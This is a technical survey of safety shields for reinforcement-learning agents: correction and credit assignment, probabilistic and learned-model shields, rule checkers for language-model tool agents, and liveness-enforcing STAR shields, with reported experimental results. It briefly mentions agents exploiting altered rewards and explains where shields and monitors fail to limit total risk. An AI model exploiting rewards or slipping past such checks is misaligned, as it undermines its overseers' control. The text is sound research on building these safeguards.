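When a post-posed shield corrects an agent's action, it is unclear what the agent should learn from the correction. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the agent proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and the environment returns a reward of 0.4. The agent can credit this reward to keeping the valve closed, which is the action that was executed. It also needs a rule for what to record for its own proposal, which was not executed.

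Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The agent can record a penalty for "open", say −1, and so learn that the proposal was bad without ever flooding the tank. Or it can record 0.4 for both "open" and its safe replacement. It then learns that the two proposals are equally good, so unsafe proposals may well remain in the final policy.

The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. An agent that received full credit for its unsafe proposals had no reason to stop making them, and a penalty, as the first section explained, does not guarantee that the agent will stop. A preemptive shield has to stay on too, because the agent has never tried the blocked actions and has learned nothing about their consequences.

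Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning configurations with ten runs each. The table gives their main results for the quadrotor with a post-posed shield that replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one.

| What the agent learns from after a correction | Result |
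|---|---|
| The proposed action with the actual reward | Worked well |
| The proposed action with the actual reward and a penalty | Highest reward and lowest override rate |
| The executed action with the actual reward | Lower reward |
| The executed action, and also the proposed action with a penalty | Lower reward |

The override rate is the share of steps at which the shield replaces the agent's action. The results for the executed action seem to contradict the usual advice. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends training the critic, which estimates the value of actions, on the executed action.

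The difference probably comes from the type of algorithm. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy. An action that the shield chose at random doesn't come from that policy, and Krasowski and colleagues saw the clearest damage with PPO. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that their current policy didn't choose, so the advice suits them better. Learning from the executed action also helped when the shield picked the closest safe action instead of a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the policy is more likely to have been able to choose such an action itself.

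A penalty is not always best either. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it could fail in other environments if the agent finds ways to exploit the altered reward. Alshiekh and colleagues had already found a case, described below, in which penalties made the final policy worse.

### Convergence

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on every finite Markov decision process, given suitable exploration and learning rates. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under two conditions, these algorithms still converge with a shield attached, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process.

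The agent has to see both the shield's state and the environment's. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. If the valve opened four seconds ago, the agent may close it, but if it opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open. An agent that sees only the level and the valve's position can't tell these situations apart, so the same choice seems to have different effects in the same state. The agent doesn't need the shield's state if the rule concerns single moments, such as "never touch a wall", and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction.

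The rule for replacing actions must also stay fixed during training. The shield may choose at random among safe actions, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the agent's ranking, but for a given state and ranking those probabilities must not change. Otherwise the agent would be learning in a changing environment.

The result guarantees the best policy that the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. It adds no guarantee for neural networks, for which convergence is much less certain even without a shield.

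### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small problems, using an ordinary desktop computer. The version published in 2018 covers only post-posed shields and replaces the experiment on the Atari game Seaquest with one on Pac-Man.

| Environment | Rules enforced | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls; do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | The shielded agent learned faster and never received a negative total reward. |
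| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only one shielded version found the best path. |
| Car driving around a block | Do not hit walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. The other still crashed at the end of training. |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen but no rescued divers | Not reported | The score did not change, and the agent broke neither rule. |
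| Water tank | Do not overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 second | Both agents found an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner. |
| Pac-Man in an 18 × 5 maze | Do not hit the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. |

One agent in the 9 × 9 grid had no shield but received large penalties for unsafe actions. It never reached the reward of the other two agents, and it didn't learn faster than the ordinary unshielded one. This fits the argument in the first section that penalizing unsafe actions is a poor substitute for prohibiting them.

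In the 15 × 9 grid, the version that found the best path submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalties for corrections. The versions with penalties, or with only one proposed action, settled on worse paths. Penalties may teach an agent to avoid the places where corrections happen, even when the best path leads through them. Rankings help because the agent's second choice is usually better than an arbitrary safe action, and because the agent can learn about several actions in one step. If all three ranked actions are unsafe, it can update its estimates for four actions, the three it ranked and the one the shield chose.

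The labels given to the shield can be simple. In the car example, they indicate only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs 12 steps to turn away from a wall straight ahead. In that time it moves fewer than 25 pixels closer to the wall, well under the 60 available.

These experiments could not show much about wrong abstractions, because the grid abstractions were exact. In Seaquest, the researchers computed the shield's inputs from the game emulator's internal state, while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable if which actions are safe depends on the environment's state.

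### Later evaluations

Such a model can be hard to obtain, as work on Atari games showed. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, from "don't lose a life" to "don't let the gun overheat". They tested seven trained agents, among the best then available, from 30 different starting points per game. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties at least once, and only four properties held for every agent. Agents with high scores tended to be safer, but no agent satisfied half of the properties.

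Giacobbe and Kroening shielded these agents by using the emulator to try out future moves. The usual way of shielding was impractical because the rules of the games are hidden inside the emulator and an abstraction would have been too hard to build. Before each action, their shield looks for a sequence of moves that stays safe for the next few steps, and it blocks actions that have no such continuation. With a horizon of five steps, the shielded agents satisfied every property whose violations follow quickly from a mistake, without any retraining.

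The method has no winning region, so it can't guarantee anything beyond its horizon. In a bowling game, the ball misses the pins hundreds of video frames after the bad throw, too late to correct it. If no safe sequence exists, the shield lets the agent take its chosen action. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences of five moves, although the shield usually finds a safe one early. For one of the two agents given a shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, with or without it.

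Krasowski and colleagues confirmed the basic claim for physical control problems. Their unshielded agents still violated the safety limits after training had converged, while the shielded ones never did and learned about as fast or faster. Replacing unsafe actions gave better results on average than choosing the closest safe action or restricting the agent's choice in advance. This is weak evidence about preemptive shields in general, because the quadrotor's actions are mostly continuous and the researchers had to invent a rather crude way to restrict them. For problems with a short list of actions, they found that restricting the choice was easy to implement and worked well.

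Koenighofer and colleagues added an example of why shielding can speed up learning. Their agent flies a delivery drone through a grid in which a second drone might try to collide with it. The shield treats the second drone as an adversary. Avoiding it is the hard part of the task, and the shield handles this, so the agent has little left to learn. The shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, without collisions. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

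They also warn that shielding can have the opposite effect, since visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and a strict shield may prevent it from finding the best policy. In another test, wind sometimes pushed the drone sideways. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on a long detour, and it earned less reward than with shields (discussed in the next section) that tolerated a small probability of a crash.

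Shielding is still rare in practice. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with strict safety guarantees, but few dealt with complicated physical systems or real applications. Pranger and Könighofer blame a lack of convenient software and the effort of building a model. Their Python library TempestPy lets users add a shield in a few lines of code and supports both placements. It has to store every state of the model separately, which limits it to small problems for now.

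The library includes a set of grid worlds and generates each one's model from the environment's definition, so the model and the environment match by construction. For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

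## Choosing an environment model: worst case, probabilities or none

The water tank abstraction lists what may happen but not how likely each event is. A designer who knows the probabilities can add them, which weakens the guarantee but usually leaves the agent more freedom. Some filters for language-model agents use no model of the environment.

| Model | What the designer must supply | What the filter can guarantee | Main cost |
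|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every event that can happen | No violation while only these events happen | It may block useful actions, or leave no safe action |
| Known probabilities | The probability of each event | A limit on the probability of a violation | Wrong probabilities invalidate the limit |
| Learned probabilities | Samples, and some knowledge of which transitions are possible | The same limit, with a stated confidence, once there are enough samples | Collecting the data |
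| None | Rules about single actions | Each action obeys the rules when it is taken | It may permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable |

### When the worst case is too strict

Suppose the tank's inlet valve jams open once in 100,000 uses. In a worst-case model, it may jam the first time the agent opens it, and the tank then overflows if nobody draws water. If the agent never opens the valve, people can drain the tank. The environment can force a violation from every state, so no shield exists. The designer can leave the fault out of the model, but then the guarantee doesn't cover it. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and motors, where ignoring faults is too optimistic and assuming that the parts always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

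Strictness has a drawback even when a shield exists. In the delivery drone example, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each grid cell, and the strict shield made it take a long detour. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded agent would. The agent learned faster with either of these shields than with the strict shield or none, although stricter shields led to fewer crashes.

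### Comparing each action's risk with a threshold

A probabilistic shield calculates how likely a violation is after each action, assuming that the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For a safe state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

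where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum for a particular action is that action's risk. In the version of Koenighofer and colleagues, the shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. They limit the calculation to h steps because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen eventually if the system runs for ever.

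Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compared each action with the safest one available. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write the rule in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a 1% risk, the shield permits risks up to 2%. The rule always permits at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. But if the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, whatever the value of δ.

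Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man and service robots, and the shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. They computed the risks using only the part of the model that matters for safety.

#### How small risks add up

Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose a drone can fly each stretch of its route fast, with a 1% chance of crashing, or slowly, with none. The shield permits any action with a risk of at most 2%. Flying fast now and slowly afterwards carries a 1% risk, so the shield permits flying fast now. It repeats the calculation on the next stretch and gets the same result. An agent that always flies fast crashes within n stretches with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

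| Stretches flown fast | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but accept it, because counting past risks instead blocks actions on account of dangers the agent has already survived. A drone that has flown fast for 50 stretches without crashing is in no more danger on the next stretch than one that has just taken off. But an operator who promises that at most 2% of deliveries will end in a crash has to count the risk of the whole flight.

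A shield with a short horizon can also miss risks. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields that learn their probabilities during training, with a 5% threshold. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. With horizons of 100 steps or more, there were no violations. In another task, where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon gradually made the agent safer but less successful.

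| Horizon | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 steps | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 steps | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 steps | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 steps | 1.5% | 1.2 |

### Limiting the total risk

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. For example, the weather might send a drone to a northern or a southern route with equal probability. Each route has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the north is safe by this standard, and so is one that takes it only in the south. A policy that takes the shortcut on whichever route it is sent to always crashes, so it exceeds the limit.

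If the drone is in the north and the agent proposes the short cut, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the south. Blocking the short cut interferes with a safe policy. If the shield permits it, it must block the southern short cut on other flights, which interferes with the other safe policy. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because every risky action is then forbidden wherever it occurs, so the shields in the previous section could be both correct and minimally interfering.

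One solution is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. A shield could permit the northern short cut and always block the southern one. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, since it can't permit any further policy without exceeding the limit. Their online method builds one by starting with only the safest actions and recording what the agent proposes. After each episode, it adds a proposal to the permitted list if the worst policy the list allows would still stay within the limit. The shield must not change during an episode. Otherwise, starting from the same list each time, it would permit the northern short cut on a northern flight and the southern one on a southern flight, and the agent would crash every time.

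The table shows results for a delivery drone whose agent ignored safety. Without a shield, the drone crashed in 24% of flights, above the 20% limit.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0% | 21% |
| Per-action threshold, relative to the safest action | 24% | 100% |
| Built online | 16% | 54% |
| Built from recorded flights | 20% | 66% |

The threshold shield never intervened, even though the agent exceeded the limit. In a power-management task, a shield of the same kind allowed an agent to fail 47.9% of the time when the limit was 1%. The constructed shields depend on what the agent tends to do. In the drone task, they permitted no more than the worst-case shield when the agent chose its actions at random.

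The agent can also decide where to take risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each state a risk budget, which starts at the overall limit. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current budget. No state may receive a budget below its minimal risk, which is the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

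These rules bound the total risk because the average budget can never exceed the initial limit. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget is also 1. If the agent reached unsafe states with a probability greater than the limit, those states alone would push the average above it.

With a limit of 2%, the drone can fly two fast stretches and must then fly slowly. On the first fast stretch, a crash has probability 0.01 and a budget of 1, which leaves a budget of (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.0101, for the other outcome. After the second, the budget is about 0.0001, too little for a third. In the example with two routes, the agent must divide its budget between north and south before the weather determines which route it takes. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' proof, because their shields receive only the actions proposed on the path taken, not the agent's plans for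 other paths.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on problems with up to about 100,000 states, including a Pac-Man maze. The agents stayed within their limits throughout training and collected more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning under constraints. But choosing budgets makes the learning problem larger, and on two tasks that involved crossing a lava field, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one. The method also requires the true probabilities of everything that affects safety.

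### Learning the probabilities

If the probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them by trying each action many times in each state. Using the observed frequencies directly is risky, because an accident that happens once in 1,000 tries will probably not occur in the first 100. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute an interval for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those intervals. If all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, which holds with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the total risk stays below the limit.

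The guarantee begins only when the intervals are narrow enough for some policy to meet the limit even with the worst values. Before that, no shield can be built. Suppose a model has 10,000 possible transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a τ = 0.05/10,000 probability of being wrong. If an action has caused no crash in N tries, the upper end of its interval for a crash is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). This is 12% after 100 tries, 1.3% after 1,000 and 0.13% after 10,000. With a limit of 1%, the shield would still block this action after 1,000 tries without a crash.

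No number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. In their experiments, shields built from plain frequencies often broke the limit when samples were few, while shields built from intervals kept to it. They tested each configuration on only 15 episodes, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof. They collected their samples in a simulator, because doing so in the real environment would mean trying dangerous actions before a shield exists.

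Brorholt and colleagues address this problem by learning the model while the agent trains in the real environment. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. At first almost every action looks too risky, so the shield permits only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. They recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes as data accumulate.

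A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens in 5% of steps. When they made exploration obey the shield, the agent stopped looking for better routes once it had found one the shield permitted. Letting the agent ignore the shield means that safety can't be guaranteed during training. The final policies also didn't always stay below the shield's 5% threshold. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. A cautious estimate may have contributed, because it made a familiar but imperfect route look safer than an unexplored one.

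### When the agent cannot observe everything

All these shields need to know the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that see only part of it, such as a robot that can't see another robot behind a wall. Their shield keeps a list of all the states the environment could be in. After each action, it computes which states could follow from those on the list and removes any that contradict the new observation. It permits an action only if every list that could result still leaves the agent a way to stay safe.

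A worst-case environment model requires no probabilities. If the agent only has to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that can. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the transitions that can happen, because a route that exists only in the model could lead the agent into a dead end.

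Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid problems in which an agent had to reach a goal, collect rocks or catch an intruder. The table gives the average number of violations across the six problems for an agent trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
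| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield taught the agent to avoid most, but not all, unsafe actions. Some agents received the list of possible states without the shield. The list helped them learn, but they still made unsafe choices because it describes where the agent may be, not what an action will lead to.

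The shield helped most where random behaviour usually leads to a crash. In an obstacle course, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. When the agent had to evade a pursuer, the shield made little difference to the reward. It mainly blocked actions that were very unlikely to cause a collision, and a random agent still reached the goal only 8% of the time.

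### Numbers instead of finite lists

Water levels, speeds and distances can take infinitely many values. A model can divide them into cells, as the tank's abstraction does with whole litres. It must then allow every move possible from any point in a cell. Larger cells therefore make the shield block more actions, while smaller cells increase the size of the model.

Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, avoid cells by representing sets of states as formulas. The GR(1) algorithm stays the same, with its three nested fixed points, but an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas containing arithmetic, does the calculations. In the tank, for example, the level after one second with the valve open is level + inflow − outflow. The controllable predecessor of "the level is at most 99" is then the set of levels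 for which

level + inflow − outflow ≤ 99 for every inflow from 1 to 2 and every outflow from 0 to 1.

The solver eliminates "for every" by finding the worst case, an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 0. This leaves level ≤ 97, the same limit for keeping the valve open as in the previous section, but it now covers fractions of a litre too.

The method also handles recurrence conditions. In the paper's main example, a number x must stay between 0 and 6, and must fall below 1 and rise above 5 infinitely often. At each step, the environment first picks a disturbance d between −1 and 1. The system sees d and chooses a step of 1, −1 or 0, and x changes by d plus that step. A constant disturbance of −1 would cancel every upward step, so the specification assumes that d is positive infinitely often and negative infinitely often. The synthesized program steps towards one end of the range, chooses 0 when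 d plus a full step could take x out of range, and reverses direction when it reaches its goal.

Eliminating quantifiers is the slowest part of the computation. Maderbacher and colleagues simplify the formulas as they go, and this and other improvements make the method up to 100 times faster on some specifications. The problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. The sets must eventually stop changing if there are finitely many states, but otherwise each pass may remove a few more states and the computation may never end.

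Koenighofer and colleagues list several shields for continuous systems. One, by Rodriguez and colleagues, uses temporal logic in which propositions can contain arithmetic (LTL modulo theories). Maderbacher and colleagues point out that synthesis from this logic can't relate a variable's value at one step to its value at the next. It can therefore handle a rule such as "the level is below 100", but not the assumption that the level rises by at most 2 litres per second.

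### Checking rules without a model

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a payment service or a command line. Nobody has a finite model of everything these tools can affect, so developers often check each action against written rules instead. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user to confirm.

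Suppose an agent books trips under two rules: it may spend at most €1,000, and the traveller must have a return ticket before departure. It buys a non-refundable outward flight for €700, which breaks neither rule because it is within budget and departure is weeks away. The cheapest return flight then turns out to cost €400, so the agent must either exceed the budget or leave the traveller without a return ticket. A shield that assumed a return flight costs at most €400 would have blocked any outward flight above €600. A rule checker without this assumption can't detect that the first purchase already makes a violation unavoidable.

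Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and every hazardous action in their tests with embodied agents. These figures measure how well the rules cover known dangers. Rules that a language model wrote for the embodied agents caught about 71% of the risky cases. *Pro2Guard* (2025), a later system from the same group, learns a probabilistic model from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. It is a kind of probabilistic shield, and its estimates depend on how well the recorded runs represent future ones.

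### Can anyone model an open-ended environment?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model serves as the assumptions, and the safety specification serves as the guarantees.

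Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof concerns symbols, not the world they stand for. Proving that an AI system can't cause serious physical harm would require an accurate model of complex processes, such as those in the human body, and detailed measurements of their current state. Dickson doubts that either will be available in time to address the most serious threats.

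According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model doesn't have to be complete, since it can express uncertainty and leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification. They also expect AI systems to help build and check models. Work on shields supports part of this reply. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, and the shield of Carr and colleagues uses a model that allows more behaviour than the real environment does. But a shield built on such a model can also block safe actions. For example, if the model included every way an email might lead to harm, the shield would never let the agent send one.

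Work published by 2026 supports the proposal mainly for limited environments. Koenighofer and colleagues say that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The two 2026 methods that learn probabilities reduce what the designer must know in advance, but both still need a finite description of the states that matter for safety. More data can narrow the probability interval for a listed transition, but not account for a kind of event that the description leaves out. Completing that description is still an unsolved problem for an agent that works with software, money and people it has never encountered before.

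## Requiring progress as well as safety

A safety shield's specification covers only what must not happen, so a warehouse robot that never picks up a parcel complies fully. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, warns that a very high penalty for safety violations may teach an agent not to move at all. A designer who also wants parcels to arrive has to add a liveness property, such as "the robot delivers parcels infinitely often".

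### Why "eventually" is hard to enforce

A safety shield intervenes at the last moment when it can still prevent a violation. A liveness property has no such moment, because a robot that has waited a million steps could still deliver at the next one.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterizes the properties that one program can enforce by monitoring another. A monitor that can only halt the program it watches can enforce only safety properties. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some liveness properties. A shield belongs to this stronger kind because it can replace actions, but it still needs a rule for when to replace them.

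A list of permitted actions for each state is enough to guarantee safety, because an agent that switches between safe strategies is still safe. Such a list can't guarantee liveness, because switching between successful strategies can postpone success forever. For example, "deliver now", "wait one step, then deliver" and "wait two steps, then deliver" all succeed, but a shield that permits every action in these strategies also permits the agent to keep waiting and never deliver.

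The designer can turn the requirement into a safety property by setting a deadline, such as one delivery every 20 steps. But the designer has to know a deadline that the robot can always meet, and the shield has to count the steps, which enlarges the game.

### Keeping success possible

The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the agent inside the GR(1) winning region, so from every state the agent visits, some strategy can achieve the liveness goals if the environment meets its assumptions. But the agent need not follow that strategy, and the paper acknowledges that liveness remains achievable but is "strictly not enforced".

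Suppose a robot starts in the left of two rooms and must visit the right room infinitely often. In the left room it can stay, cross to the right, or close the door, which then locks permanently.

| Shield | What it blocks | How the robot can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against collisions only | Collisions | It locks the door, or stays in the left room for ever. |
| Winning region | Collisions and locking the door | It stays in the left room for ever. |
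| Enforced progress | Collisions, locking the door and endless delay | It can't, if the model is right. |

If the robot earns its reward in the left room, training will teach it to stay there. Its override rate under the winning-region shield will then be zero, even though it never does its job. The paper's experiment with the Atari game Seaquest has the same limit. The shield can't make the submarine reach the divers, so a run counts as successful if the submarine never runs out of oxygen, whether or not it reaches them.

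If a policy gives every permitted action some probability, the robot eventually crosses with probability 1. But Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the STARs* that such policies may reach their goals extremely rarely. If the route takes five moves in a row and the policy chooses each with a probability of 1%, only one attempt in ten billion succeeds on average.

### Strategy templates

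Anand and colleagues developed a shield that makes progress happen. They call it a STAR, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield. It uses strategy templates, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, introduced as a compact description of many winning strategies. The same kinds of template had first described assumptions about an environment, in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*. A strategy template consists of three sets:

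- S contains moves that the system must never make.
- D contains moves that it may make only finitely often.
- The third set contains "live groups" of moves. If the game visits the starting states of a group H infinitely often, the system must make some move from H infinitely often.

As a formula, the template is

G ¬S ∧ FG ¬D ∧ (GF source(H) → GF H) for every live group H,

where S, D and H mean "the system makes a move from this set" and source(H) means "the game is in a state where some move in H starts".

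In the two-room example, S contains locking the door, D is empty, and the only live group contains the move from left to right. A robot follows this template if it crosses immediately or waits 10 or 1,000 steps before each crossing, but not if it stays in the left room forever. The template thus covers infinitely many winning strategies without listing them.

The 2023 paper illustrates all three sets with a game on states named a to f.

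| Requirement | Template |
|---|---|
| Never visit f. | Never move from d to e. |
| Visit c or d infinitely often. | If the game visits a infinitely often, move from a to c or from a to d infinitely often. |
| Visit b only finitely often. | Make moves that lead unavoidably to b, such as the one from a to b, only finitely often. |

A system that follows all three templates meets all three requirements. The templates also allow alternative moves. If the move from a to d becomes unavailable, for example because a motor fails, the system can use the move from a to c without solving the game again.

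The algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal. It first collects the states from which the game must reach the goal whatever either side does. It then finds the states from which the system can force the game into that set in one step, and the moves that do so form a live group. The algorithm adds these states to the set and repeats until it has covered the winning region. This produces layers around the goal, with a live group leading from each layer to the next one in. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than solving the game by the standard method.

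Templates for different goals can conflict, for example when one forbids every move in another's live group. The program then has to recompute part of the solution, and it may miss a solution that exists. In tests on more than 1,400 games, Anand and colleagues nevertheless found the full winning region every time. When goals arrived one by one, their tool was also much faster than a standard solver, which had to restart after each addition.

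### Changing the probabilities

A STAR acts on a trained policy that assigns a probability to each action. It doesn't need to know how the policy works or what rewards it maximizes. For each live group, the shield counts the visits to the group's starting states since the agent last made a move from the group. For each move in D, it counts how often the agent has made that move. If the policy gives an action a the probability μ(a), the shield calculates a new weight:

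- 0 if a is in S;
- μ(a) − β × count if a is in D;
- μ(a) + β × count if a is in a live group;
- μ(a) otherwise.

The enforcement parameter β, which the paper writes as γ, determines how strongly the counts matter. The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again.

Suppose the robot's policy in the left room is to stay with probability 0.90, cross with probability 0.05 and lock the door with probability 0.05. With θ = 0.05, the shield gives the following probabilities of crossing.

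| Steps already spent in the left room | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 53.8% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 37.9% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Steps until crossing is certain | 1,705 | 171 | 18 |

When the probability of staying falls to θ, the shield removes that option and the robot is certain to cross. After it crosses, the count returns to zero and the shield leaves the policy mostly unrestricted again. For moves in D, the count never returns to zero, so the shield permanently blocks a move after at most about 1/β uses.

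Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in the longer first version of *Follow the STARs*, prove that the shielded agent always follows the template and therefore achieves its goal from any state in the winning region. If the template contains only live groups, the agent can visit a group's starting states at most

K = (1/θ − 1)/β

times before it makes a move from the group (or once, if K is less than 1). With θ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, K is 190. This bound applies to one layer. If the goal is three layers away and the environment can push the agent back to the start after each advance, the limits multiply, and the agent may need up to 190³, or about 6.9 million, visits to the outermost layer. "Eventually" can therefore still be a long time.

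### Progress against reward

A small β changes the policy little but allows long delays. Anand and colleagues prove that, with small enough β and θ, the loss of discounted return can be as small as the designer likes if every state is in the winning region. Discounting makes late rewards almost worthless, so the agent loses little if it postpones its detour long enough. The result may be less useful to an operator who needs a delivery soon.

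If the agent maximizes its average reward over an infinite run, it must be able to return from the detour as well as postpone it. If the door opened in only one direction, a single crossing, however late, would end all reward from the left room. The proof for this case therefore requires that every state be reachable from every other. For goals that the agent can reach whatever the environment does, the designer can also choose parameters that guarantee a minimum frequency of visits to them. In a model with 100 states, this frequency can be as high as one step in 100.

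The designer can change β during operation. A robot might use a low value while its battery is full and a high one when it urgently needs to reach the charger.

### Experiments with STARs

Anand and colleagues first tested the shield on 383 random grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. In each grid, they trained a robot to maximize its average reward, then used the shield to make it keep visiting a separate goal region. The rewards were close to this region in 194 grids and far away in 189. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

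A higher β led to more visits to the goal region and less reward, and the loss of reward was steeper when the two regions were far apart. A baseline without the shield simply made the policy more random. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the goal region much more often than the baseline robot, which wandered around the grid and reached the goal by accident. The baseline's visits stayed low no matter how much randomness was added. The closest earlier shield for liveness could not be included in the comparison because it was not publicly available.

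A second test, in the game Overcooked, measured only computing time. Two agents prepare soups in a shared kitchen, and the shield had to ensure that they kept making soups that met extra recipe requirements. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield for the largest took about an hour.

The third test used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose state has eight continuous dimensions. The researchers trained an agent to land it safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at random and used the shield to steer the lander there. The shield's model was a 60 × 60 grid that recorded only position, and in that model every action moved the lander exactly one cell.

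| Version | Landed on the pad (200 runs) | Average steps to land on it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR | 87% | 4,650 |

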